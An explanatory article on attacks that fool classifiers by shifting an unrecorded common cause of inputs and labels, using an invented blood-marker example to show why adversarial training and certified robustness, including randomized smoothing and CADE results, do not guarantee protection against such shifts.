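# Robustness guarantees against attacks through hidden confounders

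## What is an attack through a hidden confounder?

A classifier takes an input X, such as a photograph or a blood reading, and guesses a label Y, such as the name of an object or a diagnosis. Developers build most classifiers by machine learning, which means fitting a model to guess well on many collected pairs of inputs and correct labels. An attack through a hidden confounder makes such a model fail by changing a common cause of X and Y that nobody recorded in the data. The attacker does not tamper with individual inputs. In the medical example, every patient is real and every reading is accurate, but the model makes far more errors than expected from its tests because the mix of cases has changed in a way that the inputs do not show.

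Research on attacks against classifiers has mostly studied tampered inputs rather than hidden confounders, and the best-known defences address tampering.

### Tampered inputs

An adversarial example, in the definition that Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt, is any input that an attacker designs on purpose to make a model err. The definition is broad: it requires an attacker and an error, and it does not require any alteration. Most work on defences uses much narrower rules, which Gilmer and colleagues pieced together from well over fifty papers. The attacker receives a case (x, y) at random from the data and may add a change δ to the input, as long as the size of δ stays within a limit ε. Inside that limit the attacker looks for the most damaging change:

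δ_adv = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that maximises L(x + δ, y)

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, for instance the largest change to any single pixel. The perturbation set contains every altered input the attacker may submit, which under these rules means every point within distance ε of x. A defence does well if the model still outputs y for the worst input in the set. The true label remains y because such a small change to a picture of a dog should not make it a picture of something else.

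Gilmer and colleagues criticized these rules. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, and found no compelling example. They also described the test set attack, in which the attacker submits a genuine input and hopes the model gets it wrong. A genuine input is one that the data-generating process produced and nobody altered afterwards. Any model that makes errors on its test data is open to this attack, but the attack is weak when errors are rare, because the attacker has to wait for an input the model gets wrong. A hidden confounder is one way an attacker can make such inputs common.

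### Causes that nobody recorded

The language for describing this comes from the theory of causality. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, review the standard formalism, the structural causal model. It is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise:

V_i := f_i(direct causes of V_i, N_i)

The sign := marks a one-way assignment. Changing something on the right changes V_i, but changing V_i does not change its causes. Two variables can therefore move together without either causing the other. For example, the frequency of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, but a third factor, such as economic development, may drive both. Such a factor is called a confounder. A hidden confounder, written U from here on, causes both the input and the label but is missing from the data.

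An intervention changes one of the equations from outside. It can fix a variable at a constant value or shift the variable's distribution, and either way the other equations stay the same. Schölkopf and colleagues treat this stability as a principle about how the world is structured, and illustrate it with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different altitudes, but the way altitude affects temperature should be nearly the same in both. This stability is an assumption and could fail in a given case. Everything below about attacks through U depends on it, because the attacker is supposed to change how common U is without changing its effects.

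*CausalAdv* (2021) describes the tampering attack in the same language, as an intervention on the input whose mechanism computes the worst change from the input, the label and the model's parameters. An attack through a hidden confounder intervenes on U instead, and X and Y then both follow from the new U by their usual equations. The true labels may therefore change along with the inputs, which the perturbation rules never allow. The attack also differs from the counterfactual adversarial examples in *Where and How to Attack?* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which are made by altering an input and then updating whatever the alteration would have caused. The phrase "hidden confounder attack" comes from *Structural causal models reveal confounder bias in linear program modelling* (Zečević, Dhami and Kersting, 2024), whose theorem concerns linear programs, not classifiers.

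### The marker example

An invented medical example shows how much damage such an attack can do. A hospital screens patients for a disease with a single blood marker. Y is +1 for a patient who has the disease and −1 for one who does not. The hidden confounder, U, is a past exposure, say to an industrial solvent, that the hospital does not ask about. In the training data, 5% of patients have had the exposure. The probability of disease is 0.9 for patients who have had it and 0.5 for those who have not.

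The marker X follows a normal distribution with variance 1. Without exposure, its mean is 3Y, so sick patients have readings around +3 and healthy patients around −3. With exposure, its mean is −3Y, which reverses the signs. The model predicts disease when X is positive and no disease when X is negative.

This model is good by ordinary standards. The best possible rule that uses only X has a threshold of about −0.015 instead of 0 and is barely more accurate. A hospital that tested the model on more patients from the same population would find an error of about 5% and have no reason for alarm.

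That 5% is an average over two very different groups. The stratum error e_u is the model's error rate among cases that share one value u of the hidden confounder. An unexposed patient gets a wrong answer only if noise carries the reading across zero, a distance of three standard deviations, and this happens 0.135% of the time. For an exposed patient the same event is the only way to get a right answer, so the stratum error is 99.865%. Since every patient belongs to one stratum or the other, the overall error is the average of the stratum errors, weighted by how common each stratum is:

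error = P(U = 0) · e₀ + P(U = 1) · e₁

in training: 0.95 × 0.135% + 0.05 × 99.865% = 5.1%

with exposure at 80%: 0.20 × 0.135% + 0.80 × 99.865% = 79.9%

The attacker in this example only raises the frequency of exposure from 5% to 80%. No reading is false, and the model and its error within each stratum are unchanged. The overall error rises because the exposed stratum now has more weight. Each additional percentage point of exposure adds almost exactly one percentage point to the overall error, because the two stratum errors differ by almost 100 percentage points.

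The example is deliberately extreme. Few real exposures would reverse what a diagnostic marker indicates, and a confounder that only weakened the marker would do less harm. Still, a hidden cause can make a model get the direction of a relationship wrong even when the direction is the same in every group. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) simulates data from several environments that differ in the average value of a hidden confounder. The outcome rises with X within each environment, but a linear regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Several methods designed for changing environments make a similar error.

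### Three ways to obtain harmful genuine inputs

Two kinds of attacker could raise exposure to 80%, and a third gets harmful cases without considering exposure. We need to distinguish the three because each holds a different part of the distribution fixed, and a guarantee can only use what stays fixed.

One kind of attacker chooses which cases arrive. For example, somebody with influence over referrals might send the clinic mostly patients from the district around the solvent plant. This changes which patients the clinic sees, but not anyone's health. Selecting on a variable changes how common its values are, but not the distribution of the other variables given each value. An attacker who selects on exposure therefore leaves P(X, Y given U) unchanged. Selecting only on the marker reading would instead leave P(Y given X) unchanged, and selecting only on diagnosis would leave P(X given Y)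 unchanged. Gilmer and colleagues touch on this freedom when they ask whether the attacker gets to pick the starting point. Someone who wants to fool a self-driving car could, in the worst case, pick any naturally occurring stop sign.

Another attacker sets the hidden cause, here by releasing the solvent. This is an intervention on U in the strict sense. People who would have been unexposed are now exposed, and some of them fall ill as a result. The equations that produce Y and X from their causes stay fixed. In the marker example this again means that P(X, Y given U) stays fixed, so releasing the solvent and redirecting the referrals both give an error of 79.9%. Setting U is the same as selecting on U only when no other variable causes U and also affects X or Y by another route. For example, if older people were both more likely to be exposed and more likely to have the disease for other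 reasons, the exposed patients in the old data would be older than the ones the attacker newly exposes, and the stratum error from the old data would be wrong for the new patients.

An attacker can search for natural inputs that fool a model without knowing anything about causes, by trying genuine inputs and keeping the ones the model gets wrong. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) wrote rules for a contest that allowed this. Attackers could submit any picture that human judges unanimously and easily call a bird or a bicycle, including pictures found by guess-and-check. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) refers to a hypothetical "adversarial photographer", who fools models using only photographs of the real world, and notes that this attack had received little empirical study. Gilmer and colleagues collected informal examples from Twitter,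 where people had fooled an app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. Some of the pictures were staged, but others were ordinary photographs of things like a granola bar or a traffic cone.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) ran the most systematic search of this kind in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded large numbers of labelled photographs and discarded those that a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, got right or nearly right. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. The filter left 8,925, a second pass for variety left 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 of those by hand. The finished collection, ImageNet-A, holds 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 classes. The researchers estimated that people classify roughly 90% of them correctly. A different network, DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, got about 2% right. That figure describes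 the image classifiers of that period and is little evidence about current ones. The more lasting result is that the failures transfer from one model to another, so the searcher does not need access to the model under attack. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) applied the idea to object detectors and described unmodified images as a less restricted threat model than tampering.

Little of use stays fixed under a search, because the searcher selects on the input and the true label together. P(Y given X), P(X given Y) and P(X, Y given U) can all change, and only the distribution of other variables given both X and Y stays the same. In the marker example, a searcher who tests training-type patients finds about one failure per twenty patients. The collected failures have an error of 100% by construction, and 97.5% of them are patients exposed to the solvent, the hidden confounder, even though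 the searcher had never heard of it.

Something similar may have happened in ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and snow with shovels. Where a photograph is taken influences both its object and its background, so one could interpret the place as the hidden cause, though the researchers did not model their collection that way. Guarantees against the other two attackers also don't carry over to this one, because a bound that takes P(X, Y given U) as fixed covers someone who redirects referrals by exposure but not someone who hand-picks the failures.

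### Confounder shift and covariate shift

A confounder shift is a change in the distribution of U that leaves the distribution of inputs and labels given U the same. It is easy to confuse with the more familiar covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels given inputs does not. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) names covariate shift as one of two classical assumptions behind guarantees for a model that moves to a new population. The other is label shift, in which P(Y) changes but P(X given Y) does not. If two hospitals serve different demographic groups, and group membership influences both the measurements and the disease, neither assumption holds.

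A short formula, which *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (2024) uses for the same purpose, shows why P(Y given X) moves:

P(y given x) = Σ_u P(y given u, x) · P(u given x)

The first factor, which describes what a reading means for a patient whose exposure is known, stays fixed. The second is the share of exposed patients among those with that reading, which changes whenever exposure becomes more common.

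In the marker example, an unexposed patient with a reading of −3 is almost certainly healthy and an exposed one is almost certainly sick, so the chance of disease at that reading is practically equal to the share of patients with that reading who are exposed. In training, such readings come mainly from unexposed healthy patients (0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475) and exposed sick patients (0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045), so the chance of disease is 0.045 / 0.520, or about 9%. If exposure rises from 5% to 80%, the two weights become 0.10 and 0.72, and the chance of disease at the same reading rises to 0.72 / 0.82, or about 88%, which reverses the diagnosis.

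| Marker example | Exposure 5% | Exposure 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 52% | 82% |
| Patients with a negative reading | 52% | 82% |
| Sick patients with a negative reading | 9% | 88% |
| Chance of disease at a reading of −3 | 9% | 88% |
| Chance of disease at a reading of +3 | 99% | 56% |
| Error among unexposed patients | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Error among exposed patients | 99.9% | 99.9% |
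| Overall error | 5.1% | 79.9% |

A covariate shift could look identical to the hospital. Suppose the histogram of readings changes exactly as it does under the attack, with the share of negative readings rising from 52% to 82%, but each reading keeps the meaning it had in training. The model's error would then be about 7%, compared with 79.9% under the confounder shift. Nearly all of the increase in error under the attack therefore comes from the change in what a reading means, which the hospital cannot detect from the readings alone.

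The usual remedy for covariate shift fails for the same reason. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022) describes this remedy as reweighting the training cases by the ratio of new to old input frequencies, so that the old data resemble the new, and then retraining. In the marker example, this would give more weight to patients in the old data whose marker read around −3. About 91% of them were healthy, so the retrained model would still predict that such patients are healthy, and the added weight would reinforce that prediction.

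Not every change in a hidden cause has this effect. Reddy and colleagues go through the possible arrangements. If U influences X alone, and X causes Y, a change in U produces an ordinary covariate shift. If U influences Y alone, and Y causes X, it produces a label shift. When U influences both, P(X), P(Y), P(X given Y) and P(Y given X) can all change at once, as they do in the table. P(X, Y given U) still stays constant, but nobody can check or exploit this directly because U is not in the data.

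Other names for this attack include latent shift, latent subgroup shift and hidden confounding shift. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) uses a similar term, confounding bias shift, for a change in the relation between the label and the confounder. In the hospital example, that would mean that exposure stops raising the risk of disease, rather than that exposure becomes common.

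Work on confounder shift is almost entirely about unintended shifts. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of drone manufacturers whose unmeasured quality differs. A deliberate shift has the same mathematics, but an attacker can study the finished model first and then move U in the direction that makes its predictions worse. If the hospital had deployed a model that used the marker in the opposite way, the attacker would make exposure rarer. A result proved for unintended shifts therefore carries over to attacks only if it holds for every distribution of U that the attacker could bring about.

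## What do certified robustness and adversarial training promise?

The best-known defences against tampered inputs are adversarial training, which fits a model to the worst altered copies of its training inputs, and certification, which proves that small alterations cannot change a prediction. Both are defined in terms of altered copies of a given input, so neither guarantees protection against an attacker who makes a hidden cause more common without altering any input.

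### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that make the loss small on average over cases (x, y) from a distribution D. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss of each case with the highest loss in its perturbation set S:

minimise over θ: E_(x,y)~D [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

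The inner maximum is the tampering attack from the previous section, applied to one case at a time with θ fixed. The expectation E then averages these worst losses over all cases, and the developer adjusts θ to lower the average. This attacker knows the finished model and can choose a different change for every case, but cannot choose the cases themselves, which come from D as in ordinary training.

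Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. The search starts at a random point in the perturbation set, takes a small step in a direction that raises the loss, moves back into the set if the step left it, and repeats. For a handful of images, Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from 100,000 random points, and all the restarts ended at similar losses. The researchers concluded that other attacks that follow the gradient would probably not do much better, although isolated perturbations with a higher loss could still exist. Under attack, their best models in 2017 were 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

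If the adversarial loss is close to zero, no allowed change will fool the model on cases from D. In practice the loss is rarely that small, and an average can hide a group of cases on which the model always fails. In the marker example with ε = 1, the adversarial error is the share of patients for whom some reading within 1 of the true one would get a wrong answer. It is 2.3% among unexposed patients and over 99.9% among exposed ones. With 5% of patients exposed, the average is 7.2%. The attacker who raises exposure to 80% increases the average to 80.5%.

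Adversarial training would not have prevented this. The single-cutoff rule with the lowest adversarial error on the training data has its cutoff within 0.0001 of zero, so the hospital would get practically the same model.

A larger perturbation set doesn't help either. Exposure shifts the average reading of sick patients by 6, so covering this shift would take an ε of about 6. Already at ε = 3, the hospital's rule has an adversarial error of 52.5% in the training data, while a model that reports disease for everybody has 48%, so adversarial training would choose the constant model. After the attack, that model would be wrong for only 18% of patients, because exposure makes so many people ill, but a test that gives everyone the same result is useless to a hospital.

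Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, allow perturbation sets of any shape. They give each input x a neighbourhood N(x) containing x and its possible altered versions. If the real attacker's neighbourhoods lie inside those the developer trained against, the model's risk under the real attack cannot exceed its risk under the assumed one. If they are larger, this guarantee no longer holds, and Dai and colleagues bound the extra risk by how much the model's internal features vary across the larger neighbourhood.

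By this measure, an attacker who works through a hidden confounder is the weakest possible, because they submit x itself, which every neighbourhood of x contains. The inequality holds in the marker example, where the ordinary error is below the adversarial error both before the attack (5.1% against 7.2%) and after it (79.9% against 80.5%). But the inequality compares two errors on the same distribution, and the attack raises both by changing the distribution. A guarantee against this attacker needs to bound the maximum average error across distributions, instead of the average of the maximum error over altered copies of each input.

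### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training also cannot rule out that a better search would have found a more harmful change. Later attacks broke many defences that researchers had tested only against known attacks. A certificate avoids this problem because it proves that the model's prediction is the same everywhere in a perturbation set around one input.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a certificate that works for any classifier, however large. Randomized smoothing turns a base classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify x, g adds random noise η to it many times and returns the class that f gives most often:

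g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Suppose that f gives class A with probability at least p_A on noisy copies of x, and each other class with probability at most p_B. If an attacker replaces x with x + δ, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by δ but keeps its shape. The certificate must bound how far the distribution can shift before another class becomes more likely than A. Since f could be any function, the proof must cover the worst one that satisfies the bounds p_A and p_B.

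For class A, the worst f assigns A to exactly those points that become rarest, relative to their earlier frequency, when the cloud moves. For two normal clouds with the same spread, the ratio of the new density to the old one at a point z is

new density / old density = exp(δᵀz / σ² + constant)

so it depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and gives A to everything behind it. This step is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of statistical tests.

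Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of this function. For the region behind the boundary to have probability p_A, the boundary must lie a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x. Moving the cloud toward the boundary by ‖δ‖ shortens that distance, which leaves

P(f(x + δ + η) = A) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

The same argument for any rival class B, with the worst region on the far side of a boundary, gives

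P(f(x + δ + η) = B) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ)

Class A keeps its lead as long as the lower bound for A exceeds the upper bound for B. Because Φ always increases, it is enough to compare the expressions inside it, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

For instance, R is about 0.64 when σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about f, because for every δ longer than R, some base classifier has the same p_A and p_B but a smoothed prediction that changes at x + δ.

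For a neural network, the probabilities must be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues guessed the top class from 100 noisy copies, then used 100,000 more to compute a lower bound on p_A, with 1 − p_A serving as p_B. If the lower bound was not above one half, the procedure abstained. They capped the chance of issuing a false certificate at 0.1%. Sampling also limits the radius, since even if all 100,000 copies are classified the same way, the procedure can certify a radius of only about 4σ.

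These radii are small for photographs. A change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by its full range of 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the 2019 models classified 49% of images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, and 12% with a radius of at least 3.0.

### Constant answers and correct answers

This derivation does not use the true label. Neither does the definition of local robustness in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023), under which a model F is ε-locally robust at x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. A certificate therefore proves that the prediction is constant near an input, but checking whether the prediction is correct requires labelled data.

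Researchers often combine the two in one figure, certified accuracy, which is the share of test cases that the model classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least r. The 49% above is a certified accuracy. Because it is an average over a test set, it applies only to populations like the one the test set came from.

In the marker example we can calculate everything exactly. Adding noise to a reading x leaves its sign, and with it the hospital's prediction, unchanged with probability Φ(|x|/σ), so p_A = Φ(|x|/σ) and p_B = 1 − p_A. Putting these into the formula gives

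R = σ · Φ⁻¹(Φ(|x|/σ)) = |x|

whatever σ is. The certified radius is simply the distance from the reading to the cutoff at zero. Cohen and colleagues proved the same for every two-class linear classifier.

For a sick, exposed patient with a reading of −3, the model reports no disease, with a certified radius of 3. The certificate is valid because no change smaller than 3 would alter the model's answer. But that answer is wrong for this patient, and for any other sick patient with a nearby reading.

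| Marker example, radius 1 | Exposure 5% | Exposure 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and certified | 92.8% | 19.5% |
| Wrong and certified | 4.9% | 78.2% |
| Not certified | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The attack does not change the bottom row of the table. Exposure reverses the sign of the average reading but keeps its distance from zero the same, so |X| has the same distribution in both strata. A hospital tracking its certificates would see 97.7% of patients certified at radius 1 and a median radius of about 3, both before and after the attack. The share of wrong answers among the certified answers would rise from 5% to 80%. In a less symmetrical example, the radii might shift and give some warning, but the theory of certificates does not guarantee this.

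Mangal and colleagues point out that people use "certified defence" to mean several things. It can mean training a model to minimise its worst-case loss, measuring certified accuracy on a test set, or checking each new input and withholding the prediction if the check fails. The first two produce averages over a distribution, which a confounder shift makes out of date. The check on each new input remains valid under the shift because it doesn't depend on where the input came from. But it only checks that the prediction is constant near the input, and in the marker example it would withhold 2.3% of predictions both before and after the attack.

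### What is a certificate worth?

Attackers can also produce certified wrong answers by tampering with inputs. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which makes a certified classifier mislabel a photograph and issue a certificate for the wrong label. The attack makes a change that is larger than the certified distance but hard to notice. It penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large shifts in average colour, and changes that differ between the red, green and blue channels. The resulting change is mostly a smooth lightening and darkening of the picture. Against randomized smoothing, the attack optimises the change over 400 noisy copies at once, so that the whole neighbourhood of the altered picture gets the same wrong label.

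On CIFAR-10, the attacked pictures had larger certified radii on average than the natural ones at every noise level that Ghiasi and colleagues tried. At σ = 0.5, the mean radius was 0.65 for attacked pictures and 0.47 for natural ones. Their summary describes the attacked radii as larger in general, but on ImageNet they were about equal to the natural ones at σ = 0.25 (0.31 against 0.30) and clearly smaller at σ = 0.5 (0.38 against 0.61). To save computation, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each ImageNet picture, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. A large certified radius is therefore no evidence that a picture is clean, though an unusually small one may hint at tampering in some settings.

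Each of these certificates correctly ruled out a label change within its radius, but the attacker had altered the image by more than that radius.

In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) obtained certificates for wrong labels with much smaller changes to the image. Their attack alters only the regions that matter most to the classifier and follows the outlines of objects so that the edits look natural. It assumes full knowledge of the model and its noise level. They tested it on ImageNet against plain smoothing, an ensemble of smoothed models, and DensePure, a defence that first removes the noise with a generative model. DensePure resisted the attack best. The attack could also target a label chosen in advance, though this was harder. Vo and colleagues stress that the certificates remain mathematically correct, and they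 advise caution in treating them as a sign that a label is right.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a certified radius only bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, although papers on certification usually describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The two descriptions match if the original prediction is correct, which researchers know for their test sets but a hospital does not know for its patients. Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class with probability 0.75. With two classes, the smoothing formula gives this classifier a certified radius of 0.67σ at every input.

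The 2025 position paper objects partly to how people will react to the word "guaranteed". A deployer who believes that a model is certifiably secure may not bother with other protections, so the paper argues that certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security". Certificates can also help an attacker directly by showing where not to search. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, used them to find smaller harmful changes than comparable attacks did. Still, the position paper accepts the mathematical result that the prediction will not change if the attacker really cannot move an input further than the certified radius.

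Mangal and colleagues argue that certification is worth pursuing. They concede that practitioners have not widely adopted certified defences and that real attackers don't have to stay inside a small ball around the input. But they consider resistance to small changes a minimum requirement, because a model that fails when somebody slightly changes a few pixels is unlikely to be safe against anything worse. Certification also ends the cycle in which each new attack defeats the last defence, at least for attacks inside the ball.

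The minimum-requirement argument seems right, and an attacker who shifts a hidden confounder may well tamper with inputs too. But being a minimum requirement does not make certification evidence about the confounder. In the marker example, the hospital's rule meets the requirement for nearly every patient and still fails.

Mangal and colleagues also argue that a model can in theory be accurate, robust and easy to certify, provided that cases with different labels are well separated. This condition fails in the marker example, because healthy unexposed patients and sick exposed ones have the same readings. It is more plausible for photographs of hummingbirds and shovels, which people can label correctly whatever the background. A model for those photographs could in principle be accurate, robust and unaffected by the hidden cause. But a certificate would not show whether a particular model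 had achieved all this, since a model that relies on the background can give equally constant predictions near each photograph.

### Certificates for rotation, brightness and learned changes

Much of this work uses perturbation sets of small changes to individual pixels. Researchers have extended certificates to changes such as rotation or brightness, which can alter pixel values a lot but leave the picture's content the same. This brings certification closer to dealing with a hidden cause, because the certificate now covers changes in a factor behind the picture, such as the amount of light.

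The method describes the change with a few parameters and smooths over those. Let τ(θ, x) be the picture x after a transformation with parameter θ, which here is a setting such as brightness, not the model's weights. The smoothed classifier averages the predictions for τ(θ, x) over random values of θ. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with some other parameter. For example, shifting a picture by 3 pixels and then by 4 is the same as shifting it by 7. For simple cases like this, with normal noise on θ, Cohen and colleagues' formula for R still holds, but R is now a range of parameter values instead of a distance between pictures.

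Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023), in *General Lipschitz*, certified resolvable transformations, and combinations of them, by bounding how fast the smoothed prediction can change as the parameter moves. With a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, they got these results:

| Transformation | Range covered | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | −0.4 to 0.4 | 69% |
| Contrast factor | 0.6 to 1.4 | 68% |
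| Gamma correction | 1.0 to 2.0 | 66% |
| Gaussian blur radius | 1 to 4 | 59% |
| Shift of the picture | up to 56 pixels | 49% |

Many realistic changes, such as zoom blur and pixelation, are not resolvable, and some have no simple formula. Hao and colleagues trained a second neural network to imitate such a transformation. This network encodes the transformation's parameter and the picture separately, adds the two codes together, and turns the sum into an altered picture. Extra noise introduced when the codes are added makes a proof possible. The proof covers the imitation and extends to the real transformation if the imitation is accurate enough, which Hao and colleagues argue it is in practice.

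*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) learns the perturbation set from examples of altered inputs. It uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that generates new versions of an input from a short numerical code. The set consists of everything the network generates from codes within a certain distance of zero. The paper uses such sets for both adversarial training and certification against common image corruptions and changes in lighting. The method needs data that show the alterations, though, and any guarantee covers only what the network has learned to generate.

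### Could a perturbation set cover a hidden confounder?

A developer could try to treat U as a parameter, like brightness, and certify that the model's answer stays the same when exposure to the solvent changes. This would require a known map from U to the input, a limited range for U, and a label that does not depend on U. Each of these conditions is hard to meet for a hidden confounder, although a cause that affects only the picture, such as lighting, can meet all three.

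The map would have to take any patient's reading to the reading the same patient would have had with a different exposure. In the marker example, if a patient's diagnosis and random noise stay the same, becoming exposed changes the reading from x to x − 6Y. The map therefore depends on the label, which the model is meant to predict. Even if it didn't, the hospital could not learn the map, because it never recorded who was exposed. Learned perturbation sets have the same limitation, since training the network requires examples of what U does to an input.

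A limit on the range makes sense for brightness, where −0.4 to 0.4 describes a definite amount of light. An unrecorded cause has no scale on which to state such a limit. In the marker example, exposure is either absent or present, so a certificate has no small change to start from. An attacker who redirects referrals changes which patients are sent, so a map that transforms one patient's reading does not describe the attack.

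The most serious obstacle is that the correct label can change. A brighter photograph keeps its label, so the developer wants the answer to stay the same. But exposure to the solvent makes some people ill, which changes the right answer for them. If exposure never protects anyone from the disease, the rise in its probability from 0.5 to 0.9 means that 50% of newly exposed patients were already sick and remain so, 40% go from healthy to sick, and 10% stay healthy.

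For patients whose diagnosis stays the same, the reading changes by 6, from about +3 to −3 or the reverse. A certificate with a radius of 3 does not cover a change that large. For patients who fall ill, the reading does not change, because the illness and the exposure each flip the sign of its average and so cancel out. The model therefore predicts "no disease" both before and after exposure, and only the first prediction is correct.

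## Do such attacks defeat adversarially trained models?

Adversarially trained image classifiers often fail when part of the scene changes, such as a shadow's length or an object's background. The highest failure rates come from CADE, an attack by Cai and colleagues that fooled one adversarially trained model on 98.6% of pictures, compared with 0.3% for a standard pixel attack. But CADE does not change a hidden confounder, and flaws in its generated pictures explain part of its success. Experiments on backgrounds come closer to a confounder shift, and in many of them adversarial training made models depend more on the kind of correlation that a hidden cause can produce.

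### Which variables does CADE change?

In CADE (Counterfactual ADversarial Examples), Cai and colleagues sort the variables around a label Y by their causal relation to it. Parents are direct causes of Y, children are its direct effects, and co-parents are other causes of those children. A model that predicts Y will normally use all three, because each adds information. The attacker wants the model to give a wrong answer while the true label stays the same, so they can change the children and co-parents but not the parents, since changing a parent would change the label.

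Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a linear example that has one variable of each kind:

x₁ = u₁ (parent)

y = a·x₁ + u_y (label)

x₃ = u₃ (co-parent)

x₂ = b·x₃ + c·y + u₂ (child)

The u terms are independent noise. If a, b and c are all 1 and every noise term has variance 1, the best linear prediction of y is

ŷ = ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₃

The model subtracts x₃ from x₂ to get a noisy reading of y, then averages this reading with x₁. An attacker who raises x₂ by 2 raises the prediction by 1, although y has not changed. Raising x₃ by 2 has no effect on the prediction, because x₂ then also rises by 2 and the changes cancel.

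The same pattern holds for nonlinear models. Cai and colleagues proved that changing a child's equation changes P(Y given X), which is what the model learned, while changing a co-parent's equation does not. They checked this on a simulated regression problem with seven input variables, using both ordinary and adversarially trained models. Changing the co-parent affected neither kind of model, but changing a child caused large errors in both. The errors were larger when the child's own effects also changed than when the attacker altered only the child.

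The result for co-parents assumes that they are among the model's inputs. If x₃ were missing from the data in the linear example, the best prediction would be ⅔x₁ + ⅓x₂. Raising x₃ by 2 in every case would then raise the prediction by ⅔ while y stayed the same. Changing an unrecorded cause of the inputs can therefore make predictions worse even if that cause doesn't affect the label.

CADE excludes hidden confounders by design because they influence the label, which makes them parents of Y. In the marker example, exposure to the solvent makes some people ill, so an attacker who raises exposure breaks CADE's rule that labels must stay the same. Unlike a confounder shift, CADE also overrides the causal equation for an effect of the label, so that a shadow, for instance, no longer follows from the light.

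### CADE against adversarially trained models

Cai and colleagues tested CADE on two image datasets. Pendulum contains computer-drawn scenes of a pendulum casting a shadow under a light. The label is the pendulum's angle, the light's angle is a co-parent, and the shadow's length and position are children. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and the model classifies each person as young or not.

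For both collections, the attack used a generative model to estimate the variables behind a picture, changed some of them, and produced a new picture from the changed variables. In their survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) divide attacks into those on pixels, those on physical objects, and those on internal representations such as these variables, which they call latent-space attacks. None of the three categories covers an attacker who only changes which genuine inputs the model receives.

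The attacks targeted two standard image networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The adversarial training covered changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel. The table gives success rates against the adversarially trained ResNet-50. In every row but the last, the attacker designed the pictures to fool the ordinary ResNet-50 and then tried them on the adversarially trained one.

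| Attack | Pendulum | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| PGD (small change to each pixel) | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| APGD-ℓ1 (limited total change) | 57.2% | 0.6% |
| ACE (colour filter) | 0.3% | 21.7% |
| SAE (colour change) | 96.5% | 13.0% |
| CADE | 98.6% | 47.0% |
| CADE with random changes | 87.3% | 25.8% |

PGD (projected gradient descent) is a search method that developers also use for adversarial training. Its 0.3% result probably overstates the model's robustness, because PGD would likely have done better if the attacker had aimed it directly at the adversarially trained network. PGD also kept its changes inside the perturbation set that the model had trained against, while CADE did not. The comparison therefore mainly confirms that the model's protection does not extend beyond that set.

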